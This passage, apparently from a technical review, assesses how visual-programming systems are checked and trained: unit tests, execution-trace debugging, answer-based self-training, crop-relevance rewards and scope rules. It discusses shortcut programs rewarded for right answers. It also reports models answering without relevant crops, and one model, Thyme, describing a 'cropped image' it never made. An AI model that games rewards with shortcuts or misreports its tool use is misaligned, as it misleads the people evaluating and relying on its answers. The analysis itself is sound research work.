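Program B is spurious. It returns the right answer on any photograph with a plastic table, so checking answers on such photographs would never expose it, but tests 1 and 3 do.

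Program A has the same score, but its logic is fine. It probably failed because the object detector mistook other tables for plastic ones. A test can therefore fail because of the program, a vision model or a bad picture, and the score doesn't show which. This may not matter when choosing a program, since A would be unreliable with this detector anyway.

Program C passed all five tests and still has a fault. Its code loops over the tables but checks the whole picture each time instead of the individual table. It could therefore fail on a wooden table among plastic chairs, a case none of the tests covers.

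The tests are often wrong. Three people judged each of 300 tests, and the majority found that the expected answer fitted the picture in 75% of them. For GQA the figure was 68%, and missing objects were the most common fault overall. If these faults are independent and each one makes a correct program fail, a perfect program with perfect vision models would pass at least four of five GQA tests only about half the time. The tests are therefore better for comparing programs than for accepting or rejecting a single one.

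### What the tests add

The table gives average accuracy over GQA and two datasets where the task is to judge whether a caption fits an image. "With fallback" means an ordinary vision model answers whenever the program crashes. Without it, a crash counts as a wrong answer.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-7B, with fallback | CodeGemma-7B | CodeGemma-7B, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 35.1 | 48.3 | 41.3 | 47.4 |
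| Most common answer of five programs | 43.3 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| Best of five programs by unit tests | 48.7 | 48.7 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

Panagopoulou and colleagues report an average gain of 11.4 points over a single program when there is no fallback, but only 1.8 points when there is one. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing programs that run at all, which a much simpler check could also do.

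The evidence on spurious programs is more encouraging but limited. Among programs with right answers, the graders rated 77% fully correct without the unit tests and 86% with them. The remainder fell from 23% to 14%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that unit tests reduce spurious programs by 40%. With 100 programs in each group, a difference of nine points could be due to chance. The share rated clearly incorrect fell from 14% to 5%.

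Unit tests can also be used to identify programs that shouldn't be trusted. Panagopoulou and colleagues switched to an ordinary vision model whenever a program passed fewer than four of five tests. Accuracy was 3.6 points higher than when they switched only after a program crashed. Some of the rejected programs would have given the right answer. The researchers inspected 40 of these and judged 65% unreliable, so the other 35% were rejected without good reason.

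### Reading the execution trace

Wu and colleagues' VDebugger runs the program on the original image and records each line of code that ran and how each variable changed. A language model called the critic uses this trace to estimate whether the program is correct. If it classifies the program as incorrect, it also marks the faulty part, and a second model, the refiner, rewrites only that part. The new program then runs, and the cycle repeats up to three times.

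In one example, the question is whether the skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The trace shows that the variable `colors` contains two different values, yet the program returns "yes". The critic marks the last line, and the refiner corrects it.

To train both models, Wu and colleagues needed pairs of correct and faulty programs. They generated programs for existing questions and treated those that gave the right answer as correct. They then removed a random piece of each correct program and had a language model fill the gap, keeping the new version if it gave a wrong answer. The language model usually restored working code, so they barred it from its most probable choice at points where it was uncertain. This raised the success rate for producing faults on TallyQA from 3.7% to 38.9%. The process produced 47,678 pairs.

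Debugging raised the accuracy of programs written by CodeLlama-7B from 43.1% to 46.3% on GQA, and from 51.7% to 53.6% on average over six datasets. It also helped with programs written by GPT-3.5, most of all on NLVR2, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 68.8%. Finding faults was easier than repairing them. The critic judged 67% to 81% of programs correctly, depending on the dataset, while the refiner fixed between 10% and 57% of the faulty ones.

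The trace can expose a contradiction between steps, which neither PropTest nor a right answer would show. But the critic never receives the image, so it can identify a wrong detection only if it conflicts with something else in the trace. Its training labels were also based on answers. By Wu and colleagues' count, 40% of the NLVR2 programs labelled correct were not, and the procedure for inserting faults discarded every fault that left the answer unchanged. The critic therefore had no examples of a spurious program labelled as faulty, although those errors are the hardest to find by other means.

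### Training on programs that give the right answer

The checks so far leave the language model that writes the programs unchanged. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (Khan, BG et al., 2024) trains it without annotated programs. The method, VisReP, samples programs for about 10,000 GQA questions, runs them, and fine-tunes the language model on those that return the right answer. The improved model then writes the programs for the next round. This is a form of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

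Khan and colleagues report that training improved CodeLlama-7B by 9% on questions about images, 5% on object detection and 15% on matching captions to images, putting it ahead of GPT-3.5 on all three. These figures measure how good the answers are, and the paper illustrates the change in the programs with examples. Before training, the program for "Was plastic used to make the empty basket?" counted plastic things and empty baskets and compared the numbers. After training, it found the basket and checked whether it was plastic.

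Another example shows that the model also learned which requests the vision models can handle. To find spoons that aren't wooden, the first program gave the VQA model the question "Is this not made of wood?" for each spoon, and the VQA model got it wrong. The later program used "Is this a wooden spoon?" and kept the spoons for which the answer was "no". Both programs express the original question, so only feedback from running them could show which one works.

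Answers alone can also favour a spurious program. Suppose the language model writes a correct program and a shortcut equally often. The correct program calls the detector twice and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The shortcut always returns "yes", which is right for 90% of the training questions of this type. After the first round, the correct program makes up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 47% of the kept programs. If fine-tuning reproduces these proportions each time, its share after ten rounds is

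0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) = 24%

Training makes the correct program less likely relative to the shortcut because the detector's mistakes lower the correct program's reward. The trained language model would still be more likely to generate the shortcut even if the vision models later improved.

Panagopoulou and colleagues base the reward on unit tests instead of known answers. A program that passes at least four of five tests gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets its test score. The tests cover different answers, so a program that always returns "yes" can't pass them all. Accuracy averaged 1.3 points higher than when correct answers were rewarded, although results on GQA varied by two to five points between runs. For CodeLlama-7B on one of the caption datasets, rewarding correct answers worked better. The share of programs that crashed also fell, from 11.7% to 4.7% for CodeGemma-7B.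 The reward was introduced to reduce spurious programs, but the results don't show whether it does, because people graded only programs selected by the tests, not those written by models trained with the reward.

### Does the crop contain the object?

In many systems since 2025, code only crops or enlarges the image, and a vision-language model then reasons in text and answers the question. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such crops are relevant to the question.

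They used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. For each crop a model made, they gave GPT-4o the crop and the question and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object mentioned in the question. They counted the model's tool use as faithful if at least one of its crops did. Tool use was faithful in 57% of correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner, two open models trained with reinforcement learning to crop images.

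The criterion is lenient when a question compares two objects, because a crop of one of them is enough. But an irrelevant crop doesn't prove that the model guessed, because these models also receive the full photograph and may have found the object there.

Hou and colleagues blame the rewards. Earlier training rewarded right answers, and sometimes the mere use of a tool, but not useful results from it. Their own method adds a reward for what the code returns:

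R = λ_acc r_acc + λ_tool r_tool

The term r_acc scores the answer, and r_tool is the average score of the code steps. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives the question and a step's output, then judges whether the output provides useful evidence. It doesn't receive the code or the written reasoning, which Hou and colleagues found unreliable and resource-intensive to judge. Obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates, gets a negative score. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so the answer still counts more than the code steps.

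Training compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward, the REINFORCE baseline, from each attempt's reward. Suppose two attempts both give the right answer, but only one makes a relevant crop. If only the answer counts, both earn 1, which equals the average, so neither becomes more probable. If the answer has weight λ_acc = 1 and the crop has weight λ_tool = 0.5 (values invented for this example), the attempts earn 1.5 and 1. The average is 1.25, so training makes the attempt with the crop more probable and the other less probable.

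The table compares the resulting model, CodeV, with three others. HRBench-4K and HRBench-8K contain larger photographs. The shares of correct answers with a relevant crop are calculated from the reported results.

| Model | V\*: correct | with relevant crop | HRBench-4K: correct | with relevant crop | HRBench-8K: correct | with relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 59% | 73.1% | 34% | 69.1% | 10% |
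| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 43% | 70.1% | 29% | 68.5% | 11% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 8% | 76.8% | 1% | 71.2% | 2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 80% | 76.1% | 44% | 71.3% | 19% |

CodeV made relevant crops more often than the other models without losing accuracy. Thyme ran visual tools in fewer than 10% of its attempts and often wrote about a "cropped image" it had never made. On the largest photographs, even CodeV reached about four fifths of its correct answers without a relevant crop.

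The four models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. When Hou and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward for answers only, it increasingly reasoned in text without using tools, and its average score on perception tasks was 67.5, against 69.7 for CodeV. That comparison covers accuracy but not the relevance of the crops.

Even a relevant crop may not influence the answer. Hou and colleagues tested this on V\* by blanking out every crop, replacing it with noise or another part of the photograph, or removing it. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 8% to 10%. The other two models tested changed their answers in 1% to 6% of cases.

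Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV genuinely relies on its tools. This seems right for its reasoning text, but roughly nine out of ten answers stayed the same without a usable crop. CodeV must have drawn those answers from the full photograph, the wording of the question or guesswork. Consistent with this, the model from which CodeV was trained scored 75.0% on V\* without tools.

### Programs with a rule for when to trust them

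In *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026), the program once again produces the answer. The system writes one program for a family of tasks, such as finding paths through mazes, and reuses it for later questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro drafts the program, runs it on labelled training examples, and revises it based on which examples the program got right or wrong and on the intermediate images.

The program also returns diagnostics, such as how strongly a pattern repeats. The system uses these to find a scope rule, which decides when to accept the program's answer. Among simple rules, it chooses the one that accepts the most training examples while keeping the share of correct answers above a set minimum.

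Suppose a program is right on eight of ten training images, including all six with a pattern strength above 0.8, and the required accuracy is 95%. Accepting all ten images gives 80% accuracy, which is too low. Accepting only images with a strength above 0.8 gives 100% and covers six of the ten. To check that the rule doesn't depend on a single example, the system leaves out one example at a time and fits the rule again. It uses a program only if the rule covers at least half of the training examples.

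The user directly receives any answer to a new question that the rule accepts. If the rule rejects the answer, an ordinary agent with visual tools starts over without the program's output. For families with no program that meets the conditions, the agent gets written advice instead.

On 2,960 questions from 69 families, the average over four benchmarks rose from 66.8% to 76.1% with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, while the best competing method reached 71.7%. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average rose from 43.4% to 68.6%. A weaker agent gains more because the stored programs do the same computation regardless of the agent.

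VisualCoding also selects programs by their answers and reports answer accuracy. But each program has to work on many different images, so a wrong program is far less likely to pass by chance than on a typical GQA question, which has a single image. The scores on new questions are therefore better evidence that the programs are correct than the same scores would be for VisReP. However, the approach requires labelled examples of each question family, and a user's free-form question may not belong to any of them. The scope rule can also hide the errors in a partly wrong program by accepting it only where it happens to work.

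Liu, Jin and Li also compared returning the program's answer directly with giving the agent the same program as text or as a callable function. Returning the answer directly was more accurate. An agent can misapply even good instructions. In one maze task, its written advice was to avoid wall cells, but it described a route through a wall.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish programs that produce the answer from code that only prepares the image, and this difference determines what testing the code can establish. If the program produces the answer, running it on more images tests the computation that the user relies on. If a model answers after reading the code's output, as in CodeV, the code can pass every test and return the right crop while the model bases its answer on something else.
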